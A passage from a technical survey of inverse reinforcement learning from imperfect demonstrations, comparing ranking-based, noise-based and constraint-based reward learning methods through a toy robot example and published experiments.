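P's demonstrations include slow and medium runs, and P ranks the medium ones higher. If the reward is a weight w multiplied by speed, the predicted returns of the three routes are w, 2w and 3w. The predicted probability that P ranks a medium run above a slow one is 1/(1 + exp(−w)), which is 0.73 at w = 1 and 0.95 at w = 3. If P always ranks medium above slow, the loss keeps falling as w grows, so the final size of w depends on when training stops.

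An agent that maximises the reward takes the fast route for any positive w, whatever its size. It earns 9, more than P's average of 2.9 and P's best demonstration, which earned 5. Maximum-entropy IRL arrived at a weight of −1.34 with the same feature and demonstrator, so the ranking alone accounts for the change of sign.

P never took the fast route, however. If that route really ended in a crash worth −5, P's demonstrations and ranking would be exactly the same, and so would the learned reward. The agent would take the fast route and earn −5. The next table compares three kinds of reward, each of which gives medium a 0.73 probability of beating slow:

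| Reward | Slow | Medium | Fast | Chosen route | True return | True return if fast crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 2 | 3 | Fast | 9 | −5 |
| Closeness to medium speed | −1 | 0 | −1 | Medium | 5 | 5 |
| A separate value for each route | 0 | 1 | Undetermined | Medium or fast | 5 or 9 | 5 or −5 |

No amount of extra data of the same kind would distinguish between these rewards. If each route has its own value, the loss does not depend on the fast route's value, which therefore stays where it was initialized. Adding a crash detector would not help either, because none of P's runs contains a crash and so the ranking does not determine how heavily to penalize one. One demonstration that crashed, ranked last, would supply the missing information. Bad demonstrations can therefore be more useful to T-REX than additional mediocre ones.

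Whether a ranking leads to the fast route thus depends on which features the reward uses. Here an engineer chose speed, but a neural network learns its own features, and nobody knows in advance how they will generalize to new behaviour. Sometimes they generalize well. Brown and colleagues searched their recorded Space Invaders games for the screen with the highest predicted reward, and found one on which the player had destroyed every alien, which no demonstration had done. The network had presumably learned that fewer aliens are better, which is still true when none are left.

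### Correct comparisons that favour the wrong action

A ranking ignores how often P takes each route, but the loss still depends on how many comparisons support each conclusion. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this to construct a case in which every comparison is correct but the learned reward is wrong. There are three actions, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. One demonstrator always takes the first action, and another always takes the third. Two more usually take the second action but take the first, say, 1% of the time. The learner receives three comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the one who always takes the third action.

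The learned rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A high reward for the second action helps most in two of the three comparisons. The loss is lowest when the second action gets a reward of 1 and the best action gets 0.

This result depends on an incomplete ranking and a fixed reward budget. The example omits comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two mediocre ones, which a complete ranking would include. Adding them moves the whole budget to the best action. T-REX's network has no fixed budget, so it could give high rewards to both actions. The example is still a good reason to compare excellent demonstrations with mediocre ones as well as terrible ones. Kim and colleagues also point out that a ranking doesn't help when two demonstrators are equally good at different tasks, since neither ranks above the other.

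### Using the order in which a learner practised

In most of Brown and colleagues' experiments, a program ranked the demonstrations by their true returns, simulating a reliable judge. Outside a simulator, a person has to rank them, so researchers have looked for ways to produce rankings without human labeling.

One way to rank demonstrations is by when a learner produced them, on the assumption that later attempts are usually better. Brown and colleagues did this for their robot demonstrations, which came from a PPO agent whose policy they saved every five updates over 500 training updates. This ranking contains errors because an agent's performance sometimes drops during training, but most of the agents trained with it did about as well as agents trained with the true ranking.

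This works only if the demonstrator is improving, and P is not. P's slow and medium runs come in no particular order, so about half of the labels would be wrong and the fitted weight on speed would be close to zero. Anything else that changes over the practice period, such as the lighting in a video, could also end up in the reward.

### Making a clone worse on purpose

D-REX, or Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, creates a ranking from demonstrations that nobody has ranked. Brown and colleagues describe these steps:

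1. Behavioural cloning produces a copy of the demonstrator.
2. The program runs the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, it replaces each of the clone's actions with a random one with probability ε.
3. It ranks every run with less noise above every run with more, and does not compare runs at the same level.
4. T-REX fits a reward to this ranking and trains an agent on it.

The experiments generated 100 runs per task, with five runs at each of 20 noise levels for the robots and 20 runs at each of five levels for the Atari games. The method assumes that the clone is better than random behaviour and gets steadily worse as the noise increases. On two simulated robots and seven Atari games, average performance did fall almost steadily with added noise.

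The noise is informative because it changes some features of behaviour more than others. A feature that becomes more common as noise increases is probably bad, one that becomes rarer is probably good, and one that stays as common probably doesn't matter. For example, a clone that hobbles forwards covers less ground when half of its actions are random. A reward fitted to that difference can favour covering more ground than the demonstrator did.

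D-REX, then, compares the demonstrator with random behaviour and extrapolates in the same direction. For the robot in the room, that direction is right for Q and wrong for P:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clone's average return | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| Average return of random choices | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Clone's average speed | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Average speed of random choices | 2 | 2 |
| Sign of the learned weight on speed | Negative | Positive |
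| Return of an agent that maximises the reward | 2 | 9 |

P does worse than random, so noise improves the clone and the automatic ranking is backwards. Even when a demonstrator satisfies the assumption, the agent may do worse than the demonstrator. If the fast route ends in a crash worth −5, the average return of random choices drops to 0.67, and P does well above that. But P is still slower than random, so the weight on speed is negative, and the agent takes the slow route and earns 2, which is less than P's average. D-REX does learn to avoid the crash. This could not be learned from P's own ranking, because the fast route appears only in the noisy runs.

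If the reward has a separate value for each route and D-REX compares the clone only with completely random behaviour, the best-fitting value of a route is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the clone takes it to how often random behaviour does. For P, this is 0.74 for slow, −0.11 for medium and unboundedly low for fast. AIRL's discriminator gave the same rewards in its first round, and apart from a constant they equal log π_E, the reward that AIRL ends with. In this small problem, automatic rankings therefore recover the demonstrator's habit, just as AIRL does. D-REX can do better only when the reward uses features that extend beyond the demonstrated choices and those features distinguish the demonstrator from random behaviour in the right direction.

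### Fitting a curve of performance against noise

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and ignores the distances between them. They prove this for three runs with increasing noise and predicted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ stay fixed, D-REX's loss is lowest when

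r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2.

The middle return appears in two comparisons, ranked below r₁ in one and above r₃ in the other. The two gaps add up to a fixed total. Widening a gap reduces the loss by less and less, so shifting a little from the larger gap to the smaller one lowers the total loss until the gaps are equal. The calculation doesn't use the noise values, so noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% lead to the same spacing as 0%, 50% and 100%.

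Real performance does not behave like this. The next table uses an invented task in which returns fall along an S-shaped curve, dropping fastest at 30% noise:

| Noise in the middle run | Return on the curve | Return that minimises D-REX's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8 | 47.7 |
| 50% | 11.9 | 47.7 |

The theorem makes D-REX look worse than it is because it treats each predicted return as a number that the learner can set freely, whereas D-REX uses one network to score every run from its observations. A run with 1% noise looks almost the same as a run with none, so the network can hardly give it a return halfway to that of random behaviour. The outer returns are not fixed either, and without some limit on the network the loss would keep pushing them apart.

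Chen and colleagues also measured how noise affects performance. They trained agents with several reinforcement learning algorithms on five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks, added noise, and recorded the true returns. They then described each curve with a sigmoid:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

Here η is the noise level, c sets the height of the drop, k its steepness, x₀ its position and y₀ the vertical offset. The average R², the share of the variation in returns that a curve explains, was 0.996 for the sigmoid and 0.812 for D-REX's assumption. The sigmoid's high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because each Atari curve has only five noise levels, and a formula with four adjustable numbers will usually fit five points well. The agents in this test had also finished training, so the curves may look different for a clone of a poor demonstrator.

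The true returns are hidden when a method has only demonstrations, so Chen and colleagues' own method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), needs a substitute. It begins by running AIRL on the demonstrations, which gives an initial policy and an initial reward. It then runs the policy at many noise levels, adds up the initial reward along each run, and fits the sigmoid to these totals. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that the predicted return of every run is close to the height of the curve at that run's noise level:

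loss = (predicted return − σ(η))², averaged over the runs.

An agent then trains on the new reward. Like T-REX, SSRR cuts its runs into snippets, and each snippet gets a share of the run's target proportional to its length. If the curve gives a 1,000-step run a target of 80, every 100-step snippet has a target of 8, even one in which the robot was falling over.

SSRR fits a curve to keep the general trend in AIRL's reward and discard its errors on individual runs, which can be large. But if the trend itself is wrong, the curve preserves that too. AIRL's reward for P is highest for the slow route, so the estimated returns fall as noise makes the robot faster. The new reward that SSRR fits is then also highest for the slow route, because slow runs come mostly from the low noise levels, where the curve is high.

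### Training the discriminator on noisy behaviour

SSRR relies on AIRL's reward to estimate how quickly performance falls as more noise is added to the agent's actions, but by the end of training that reward is unreliable for noisy behaviour.

Chen and colleagues therefore developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds random actions to the agent's behaviour while collecting data for the discriminator. To compensate, it multiplies the loss on each of the agent's steps by π(a|s)/π_η(a|s), the probability of the action without noise divided by its probability with noise, so actions the agent would rarely choose without noise count for less. This corrects for the random actions but not for the states they lead to. If earlier random actions make a robot stumble, it enters a state it would not otherwise have reached, and the discriminator still learns from that state at nearly full weight if the robot's next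 action is one it would normally take.

For the simulated robots, Noisy-AIRL was trained with up to 25% noise, but SSRR scores runs with up to 100% noise, so most of the curve still depends on how well the discriminator generalises. Even so, the learned rewards matched the true ones more closely with Noisy-AIRL than with ordinary AIRL on all three robots that Chen and colleagues tested.

Automatic rankings save a judge's time but give up some of T-REX's simplicity:

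| Method | Where the order comes from | Needs the demonstrator's actions | Runs a policy to fit the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX | A judge, or the order of a learner's attempts | No | No |
| D-REX | Noise added to a clone | Yes | Yes, to make the noisy runs |
| SSRR | Noise added to an AIRL policy, scored by AIRL's reward | Yes | Yes, for AIRL and the noisy runs |

### How much the shape of the curve matters

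In *Aux-AIRL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested which parts of SSRR were necessary. They first removed the curve and fitted the new reward directly to AIRL's totals. The resulting agents did not surpass the demonstrations on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and did worse than AIRL's own policy on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, so the curve helped. But when they replaced the sigmoid with a straight line, a parabola or an exponential, the agents did about as well. On HalfCheetah, even curves drawn by hand without using AIRL's reward worked at least as well as the fitted ones.

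Their explanation is that the reward mainly needs to score noisier behaviour lower, and that how much lower matters little. This weakens the argument for the sigmoid, but not the finding that the sigmoid describes true performance well. The evidence is limited because they ran each version only three times, the results varied widely between runs, and both robots had the same goal of moving forwards quickly.

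Cui and colleagues propose Aux-AIRL, which leaves out the curve and trains in one step. It adds a term to AIRL's loss that widens the gap in predicted return between the agent and noisier versions of itself. They acknowledge that this term conflicts with AIRL's original loss, which rewards the agent for matching the demonstrator, while the new term is meant to help the agent surpass the demonstrator.

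### Alternatives to random noise

Random actions are a crude way to make behaviour worse. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that noise has little effect while a robot is idle and a large effect in the middle of a manoeuvre. Some behaviour is also worse than random. A robot that should run forwards stays where it is, on average, if it acts at random, and would do worse by running backwards. Chen and colleagues replaced the noise with several AIRL agents trained under increasing handicaps, such as fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a stronger penalty on large network weights. The weight penalty gave the most accurate reward for HalfCheetah but the least accurate of the three for the four-legged Ant, so an engineer would have to know which handicap suits the task.

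In *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) keep D-REX's noise but also use the distance between noise levels. Their network learns similar representations for runs with similar noise levels, and evaluates each step in the context of the steps around it. They assume that the difference in return between two runs is proportional to the difference in noise. Their theorem supports only part of this assumption. It shows that a small difference in noise limits how far apart the expected returns can be, but it doesn't guarantee that a large difference in noise leads to a large difference in expected returns.

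*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses differences in ability among the demonstrators instead of a ranking or added noise. Its model assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good policy with the same poor one, in unknown proportions. A classifier learns to predict who produced each step, and the method uses these predictions to estimate how skilled each demonstrator is and how likely each step is to be good. An expert then answers a few questions (at least one) to identify which policy is the good one.

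If P and Q supply equal numbers of demonstrations, maximising AIRL's reward leads to the slow route, but Pan and colleagues' approach can do better. Only Q ever takes the fast route, and P takes the slow one seven times as often as Q. Once an expert marks a fast run as good, the model ranks fast above medium and medium above slow. They also keep updating the scores while the new agent trains, whereas T-REX's reward stays fixed even when the agent reaches situations that no demonstration covered.

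## When a learned reward is good enough to surpass the demonstrator

An agent can surpass its demonstrator even if its learned reward contains errors. Brown and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for this in the paper that introduced D-REX, a method that ranks a clone's runs by how much noise they contain.

### How much error an agent can afford

Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The features can be as complicated as the activations of a neural network. The true reward in a state s is the learned reward plus an error ε(s), and ‖ε‖ is the size of the largest error in any state. If J stands for the expected discounted true return, the agent is certain to beat the demonstrations' average when

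J(optimal policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ).

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. On the right, ε_Φ is the largest difference between the agent's behaviour and an optimal policy's in the discounted total of any one feature.

The last term comes from errors in the learned reward. At worst, the learned reward undervalues every step of the optimal policy by ‖ε‖ and overvalues every step of the agent's policy by the same amount. The total error is then 2‖ε‖ per step, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the discounts 1 + γ + γ² + …. With a largest error of 0.1, the term is 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return also grows, from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 100 at γ = 0.99, so in both cases the demonstrator has to fall short of the optimal policy by more than a fifth of the range of possible returns.

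A weak demonstrator is easier to surpass because its larger shortfall leaves more room for error in the learned reward. The shortfall is 6.1 for P and 1.9 for Q, so if the right side of the condition were 2, only P would satisfy it. The same proof applies to surpassing a demonstrator's best single demonstration if the shortfall is measured from that demonstration, which gives 4 for P and zero for Q.

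An agent can fail the condition and still surpass the demonstrator, because the bound is loose. Suppose the error is 0.1 in every state. If the task never ends, a constant error leaves the best policy unchanged, yet the last term is still 2 or 20. An earlier line of the proof uses the difference between the largest and smallest errors, which would be zero here, but Brown and colleagues replace it with the simpler 2‖ε‖. The bound also includes errors in states that neither policy visits and counts harmless differences as errors. For example, a learned reward that is half the true reward everywhere has the same optimal policy, but ‖ε‖ is then half the largest true reward.

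The term ε_Φ is unnecessary if the agent fully maximises the learned reward, since the optimal policy cannot beat it on that reward. Otherwise, ε_Φ makes the condition rather circular, because it is only sure to be small when the agent already behaves much like an optimal policy. Checking the condition also requires knowing the true reward, so the condition is more useful for understanding why some demonstrators are easy to surpass than for predicting whether a particular agent will succeed.

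### How far rankings narrow the choice of reward

Brown and colleagues argue that rankings reduce the error in the reward. They give the example of a task with three actions, where one is best and the other two differ greatly in value. An optimal demonstrator always takes the best action, so a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the others fully explains the behaviour. If the best action later stops working, this reward gives an agent no basis for avoiding the worst one. A ranking of all three would have shown which action to avoid.

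They represent each possible reward as a list of feature weights and measure ambiguity as the volume of the region of weights that fit the data. Each comparison between two trajectories is a half-space constraint, which cuts the region along a flat boundary and discards one side. They prove that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the optimal policy, which is unsurprising because the ranking also identifies that policy. The proof does not cover a ranking of mediocre demonstrations, which does not include the optimal policy.

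They also calculate how quickly random comparisons would reduce the ambiguity. If each one discards half of the region that remains, removing x% of the volume takes

k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100))

comparisons. For 99%, k is 6.6, so seven comparisons are enough.

Seven comparisons is a small number, and it doesn't depend on how many features there are. But removing most of the volume of possible rewards can still leave much of the reward unknown. If a reward has 100 features and seven comparisons each reveal whether a different feature is good or bad, they remove 99.2% of the volume, but each of the other 93 features could still be either.

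Real rankings also don't provide random constraints, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling such constraints is infeasible in practice. Most comparisons in a ranking are redundant. Twelve ranked demonstrations make 66 pairs, but if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55. P's demonstrations are even more redundant, because every comparison of a medium run with a slow one gives the same constraint. D-REX's noisy runs are more varied, but this helps only if the automatic ranking is correct.

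### What unlimited data could determine

Skalse and colleagues found that, with unlimited data, a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. If a judge compares the three routes and is always right, the answers reveal only the order, so returns of 2, 8 and 9 fit the answers as well as the true returns of 2, 5 and 9. A judge who errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes prefers medium to slow 95.3% of the time and fast to medium 98.2% of the time. Those frequencies correspond to the true differences in return, 3 and 4.

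The sizes of the differences matter when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a door leads to the slow route or the fast one with equal probability. Its average return is 5.5, which is better than the medium route if that returns 5 and worse if it returns 8. A judge who never errs could still supply this information by comparing gambles instead of single trajectories. The table shows what several kinds of unlimited data leave undetermined, apart from the rewards of steps that the data cannot include:

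| Unlimited data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles over complete trajectories | The scale, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | The same, and possibly more |
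| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The scale, and in some environments much more |

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent stays in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they studied determine an optimal policy there, though error-free comparisons are a notable exception. Even a demonstrator who is far from optimal can provide enough information. If the demonstrator's errors follow the exponential model at a known rate, an agent can learn enough from unlimited demonstrations to act optimally and surpass the demonstrator's average performance.

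This does not help with P, whose errors do not follow the model. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations rarely fit such models perfectly, and they leave the consequences to future work.

The ambiguity is more serious in a new environment. When rewards can depend on the next state, a reward that fits the training environment perfectly can give an action any average reward once the probabilities of its outcomes change.

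### Separating goals from mistakes

An algorithm might try to learn how the demonstrator errs as well as what the demonstrator wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no algorithm can separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

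P might want to go fast but be too cautious, want to go slowly but sometimes slip, or have no aim and act out of habit. Each explanation can account for the same 70% and 30%. Watching P in more rooms would not necessarily distinguish these explanations, although observing more environments does help when the demonstrator is known to be optimal.

Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner. They argue that the simplest explanations include useless ones, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. A realistic explanation is longer because it also has to describe the person's biases. Reversing both its reward and its planner gives another explanation of about the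 same length with the opposite aim. This part of the argument is less formal than the first because program length depends on the programming language, and they can only argue that the result holds for reasonable languages.

If nothing is known about the planner, an agent's potential shortfall is large. Whatever policy it follows, its shortfall under some possible reward is at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

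An agent can still surpass its demonstrator despite this result, but only with some assumption that comes from outside the behaviour. T-REX assumes that a judge's ranking mostly follows the true reward, and D-REX assumes that noise makes behaviour worse. Ranking is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to rankings too unless we assume that the judge is trying to rank well and is reasonably good at it. For someone like P, who can recognise a better run but rarely produces one, that assumption is much safer than treating the demonstrations as nearly optimal.

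### Knowing which features are good

An engineer can also supply the missing assumption directly. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the engineer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. Flipping the sign of the bad features makes every weight zero or positive, and the paper then scales the weights to add up to 1.

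Their method treats learning as a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the agent look as bad as possible compared with the demonstrator. The opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on the feature that the agent has improved least. Let v* be the largest value that the agent can achieve for this smallest improvement. The guarantee is

agent's return ≥ demonstrator's return + v* − a small error,

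where the error shrinks with more demonstrations and more computation. Here the demonstrator's return is its expected return, so the comparison is with its average. The agent can always copy the demonstrator, so v* is never negative.

The algorithm repeatedly trains a policy for the current weights, then increases the weights of the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. At the end it picks at random among the policies from all the rounds. Syed and Schapire tested it in a simple driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

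| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Agent that observed the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Agent that observed the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method, which matches the demonstrator's features, reproduced both demonstrators' collisions exactly. The agent that observed the bad demonstrator did much better, but no better than an agent that had observed nobody. Its improvement came from the signs of the features, so it is weak evidence of learning from the demonstrations. With the fast demonstrator, v* is zero because that driver was already at top speed and no policy can improve every feature. The agent still cut collisions by more than half, an improvement the guarantee does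 not cover.

If the engineer doesn't know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. When every feature has unknown sign, any departure from the demonstrator makes one of each pair worse, so v* is zero and the agent goes back to imitating. For P, knowing that speed is good is enough to choose the fast route. T-REX learns the same sign from P's ranking.

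Suppose the fast route crashes and the learner also has a feature for safety. Taking the fast route would make the agent less safe than P, who never crashes, so the game rules that route out. But v* is then zero, and copying P is as good a solution to the game as always taking the medium route. The method avoids the crash that T-REX's speed reward would cause, but it no longer guarantees an improvement over P.

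### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrators with different weaknesses may together reveal more about the reward than any one of them alone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) showed that adding imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one can significantly reduce reward ambiguity. Kim and colleagues do without the optimal demonstrator in their 2026 paper, which also contains the earlier example of correct comparisons that favour the wrong action.

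Their learner receives an upper bound on each demonstrator's shortfall. It keeps a candidate reward only if, under that reward, every demonstrator's shortfall is within its bound. Each candidate reward is nonnegative and sums to 1 over all state-action pairs. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of remaining rewards can shrink but never grow.

The robot in the room shows how this works and what information it needs. Dividing the true returns by 16 makes them add up to 1, and the shortfalls become 0.381 for P and 0.119 for Q. Suppose the learner receives these exact figures as bounds. Many rewards still fit, including one that is the same for every route. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a poor baseline, such as random choices. They can also add a minimum lead of one demonstrator over another, if someone knows it.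 The results are:

| Information | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds for P and Q | 0.465 | 0.069 | 0.465 |
| Bounds, and Q's lead of 0.263 over P | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.563 |
| True returns divided by 16 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.563 |

With the bounds alone, the slow and fast routes tie, so an agent could earn either 2 or 9. Adding Q's lead recovers the true reward exactly, because all three numbers come from the true returns, which an engineer would not normally know. A smaller known lead would give less accurate rewards, but it would still break the tie in favour of the fast route.

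Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is sure to rule out more rewards if its bound is smaller than the share of time it spends on state-action pairs that nobody has visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If the newcomer spends 20% of its time on new pairs and the others have visited 100, its bound has to be below 0.002. This is demanding, partly because rewards that add up to 1 across a large environment are tiny on average. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a demonstrator with a larger bound may still help.

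Two further theorems limit the error in the remaining rewards, measured by how far truly optimal behaviour falls short under the worst of them. In the first, the error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their bounds are small. The second does not require near-optimal demonstrators, but for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's constraint must rule it out. A constraint does this best when its bound is tight, because a small change towards the wrong reward then makes that demonstrator look worse than the bound allows.

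They also prove that maximum-entropy and ranking estimators can have a constant error even when the first theorem's bound is arbitrarily close to zero. Maximum-entropy estimators can fail this way because they tend to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do most often. The proof for rankings uses the incomplete set of comparisons described earlier, so it does not show that every ranking-based method has this problem.

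The first experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. In the harder version, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest. In the easier version, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the next knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. The table gives the average shortfall of truly optimal behaviour under the learned reward, over 20 random maps:

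| Method and version | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy, one portal each | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Kim and colleagues, increasing knowledge | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Maximum entropy, increasing knowledge | 0.594 | 0.330 |

The one-portal version is the more important result, since none of the 20 demonstrators was close to optimal. Every demonstrator had the same declared bound of 0.1 despite large differences in knowledge, which suggests that rough bounds can be good enough. But a reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, because it makes all behaviour equally good, and it would teach an agent nothing. Kim and colleagues' way of choosing a reward avoids this failure, but a stronger test would train an agent on the learned reward and measure its true return. They also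 left out the ranking method, reporting that it did worse than both others and needs a strict order. Its results would have been informative for the version with increasing knowledge, which has such an order.

The language-model test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and gave dummy calls for the other four. Kim and colleagues trained the model to score responses, then measured its win rate, which is how often it scored the optimal response above one with at most one wrong call. Their method's win rate averaged 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that a constant reward would get. The scoring model could therefore identify answers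 that were better than most of those it had learned from. Kim and colleagues did not train a model to produce such answers, so it remains unclear whether one would surpass the demonstrators.

The method also needs the bounds. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. That requires some other way to judge performance, even though reward learning was supposed to provide one.

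### When the possible rewards are known in advance

Other recent theory assumes that the true reward belongs to a known set of candidates. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers questions with many acceptable answers, such as proofs or programs. Cloning methods usually need the demonstrator's policy to belong to a manageable set, but Joshi and colleagues allow any demonstrator and restrict only the rules for what counts as a good answer.

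Fitting the demonstrator's answers by maximum likelihood can fail. Suppose only answer A is correct under one candidate rule, while both A and B are correct under another. If every demonstration is A, both rules fit, so a maximum-likelihood learner may answer B to a new question, which is wrong under the first rule. Answering A would be right under either rule.

Joshi and colleagues' own algorithm chooses each answer by a weighted vote over the candidate rules. After each demonstration, it discards every rule under which the demonstrated answer is wrong. It then doubles the weight of each remaining rule under which the algorithm's answer would have been wrong, although it never learns whether that answer was correct. With a demonstrator who is always correct and a million candidate rules, it makes at most 19 mistakes. With an imperfect demonstrator, a more general version comes close to the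 demonstrator's average reward, but Joshi and colleagues do not guarantee that it exceeds that average.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies learners that can give several answers and receive the score of the best one. Suppose that one of two answers is correct and the demonstrator gives it slightly more than half the time. A learner with one answer has to detect this small preference. To come within ε of an arbitrary demonstrator's average score, where ε is now the permitted gap in performance, it can need a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε². A learner with two answers can give both, and in general needs a number proportional only to 1/ε, so reducing the gap tenfold takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times. In this example the learner with two answers always scores 1 and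 easily beats the demonstrator, but only because the demonstrator gets one attempt. A robot that has to commit to a single route would not have this advantage.

More demonstrations do not always help either. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the extra error in imitating the demonstrator, beyond that of the best-fitting reward, falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, whereas earlier guarantees for IRL gave only 1/√n. The result holds even if no available reward explains the demonstrator exactly. For P, with speed as the only feature, the best-fitting weight is the −1.34 that maximum-entropy IRL gave, so the faster rate only means that IRL needs fewer demonstrations to reach the wrong reward.

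### Demonstrators limited by their controls

Some demonstrators know exactly what to do but have poor controls. A person with a joystick may be able to move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, while the robot could move all its joints at once. Brown and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies if the agent and demonstrator have different actions, because it depends only on the states each visits. This is a promising case for surpassing the demonstrator because the demonstrations fall far short of what the robot could do but still show the goal clearly.

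*When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on progress towards the goal and ignores the demonstrator's actions. A network learns to give each demonstrated state the value δⁿ, where n is the number of steps left before the goal and δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a state ten steps from the goal has a value of 0.35. The agent's reward for a step is the increase in this value.

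An earlier version of this idea gave low values to states that the agent visited and the demonstrator had not, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead find two states on the agent's path where the network is confident and fill in smoothly changing values between them. They test confidence by running the network several times with random parts switched off and checking how much its outputs vary. Early in training they often use zero in place of the filled-in values, but they rely on those values more as training continues.

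In a small grid, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, and went along the top row and down the right-hand column. The agent could also move diagonally, but only the new method found the diagonal shortcut. In a continuous maze, where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, the agent trained with the new method always reached the goal, compared with 69% of the time for GAIL and 12% for behavioural cloning. The earlier progress-based method performed much closer to the new one, averaging 113 steps compared with the new method's 100.

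Li and colleagues also used a one-axis joystick to collect demonstrations for a WidowX robot arm, trained a policy in simulation and ran it on the real arm. The policy picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, while a behavioural clone took 100 seconds and moved much like the demonstrator. SSRR, which fits a curve of performance against noise, did not learn a successful policy from constrained demonstrations, plausibly because adding noise to slow movements does not show that faster ones would be better.

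The method assumes that the final state of a demonstration is what the demonstrator wanted. For P, all three routes would then count as successful, and discounting would make the fast one best. If the robot crashed on the fast route before reaching the far wall, the agent would discover during training that it had not reached the goal. But if the robot knocked over a glass and then reached the wall, the run would still earn the reward for success. Li and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with a clear goal state, which excludes tasks where how the robot reaches the goal matters as much as reaching it.

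## How adversarial methods perform against their demonstrators

Adversarial methods reward an agent for behaving like its demonstrator, so a fully successful agent should match the demonstrator's average return but not exceed it. In most experiments, agents either match that average or fall short of it. The main exception is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on which GAIL has scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

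### Learning from near-optimal experts

Fu and colleagues gave AIRL 50 demonstrations on each of four simulated control tasks, again by an agent they had trained on the true reward. Nothing about the tasks changed between training and testing, so the main version of AIRL could use a reward that depends on actions. The scores are means over five runs:

| Task | Expert | AIRL | AIRL, state-only reward | GAIL |
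|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −226.0 |
| Ant | 1537.9 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1358.7 |
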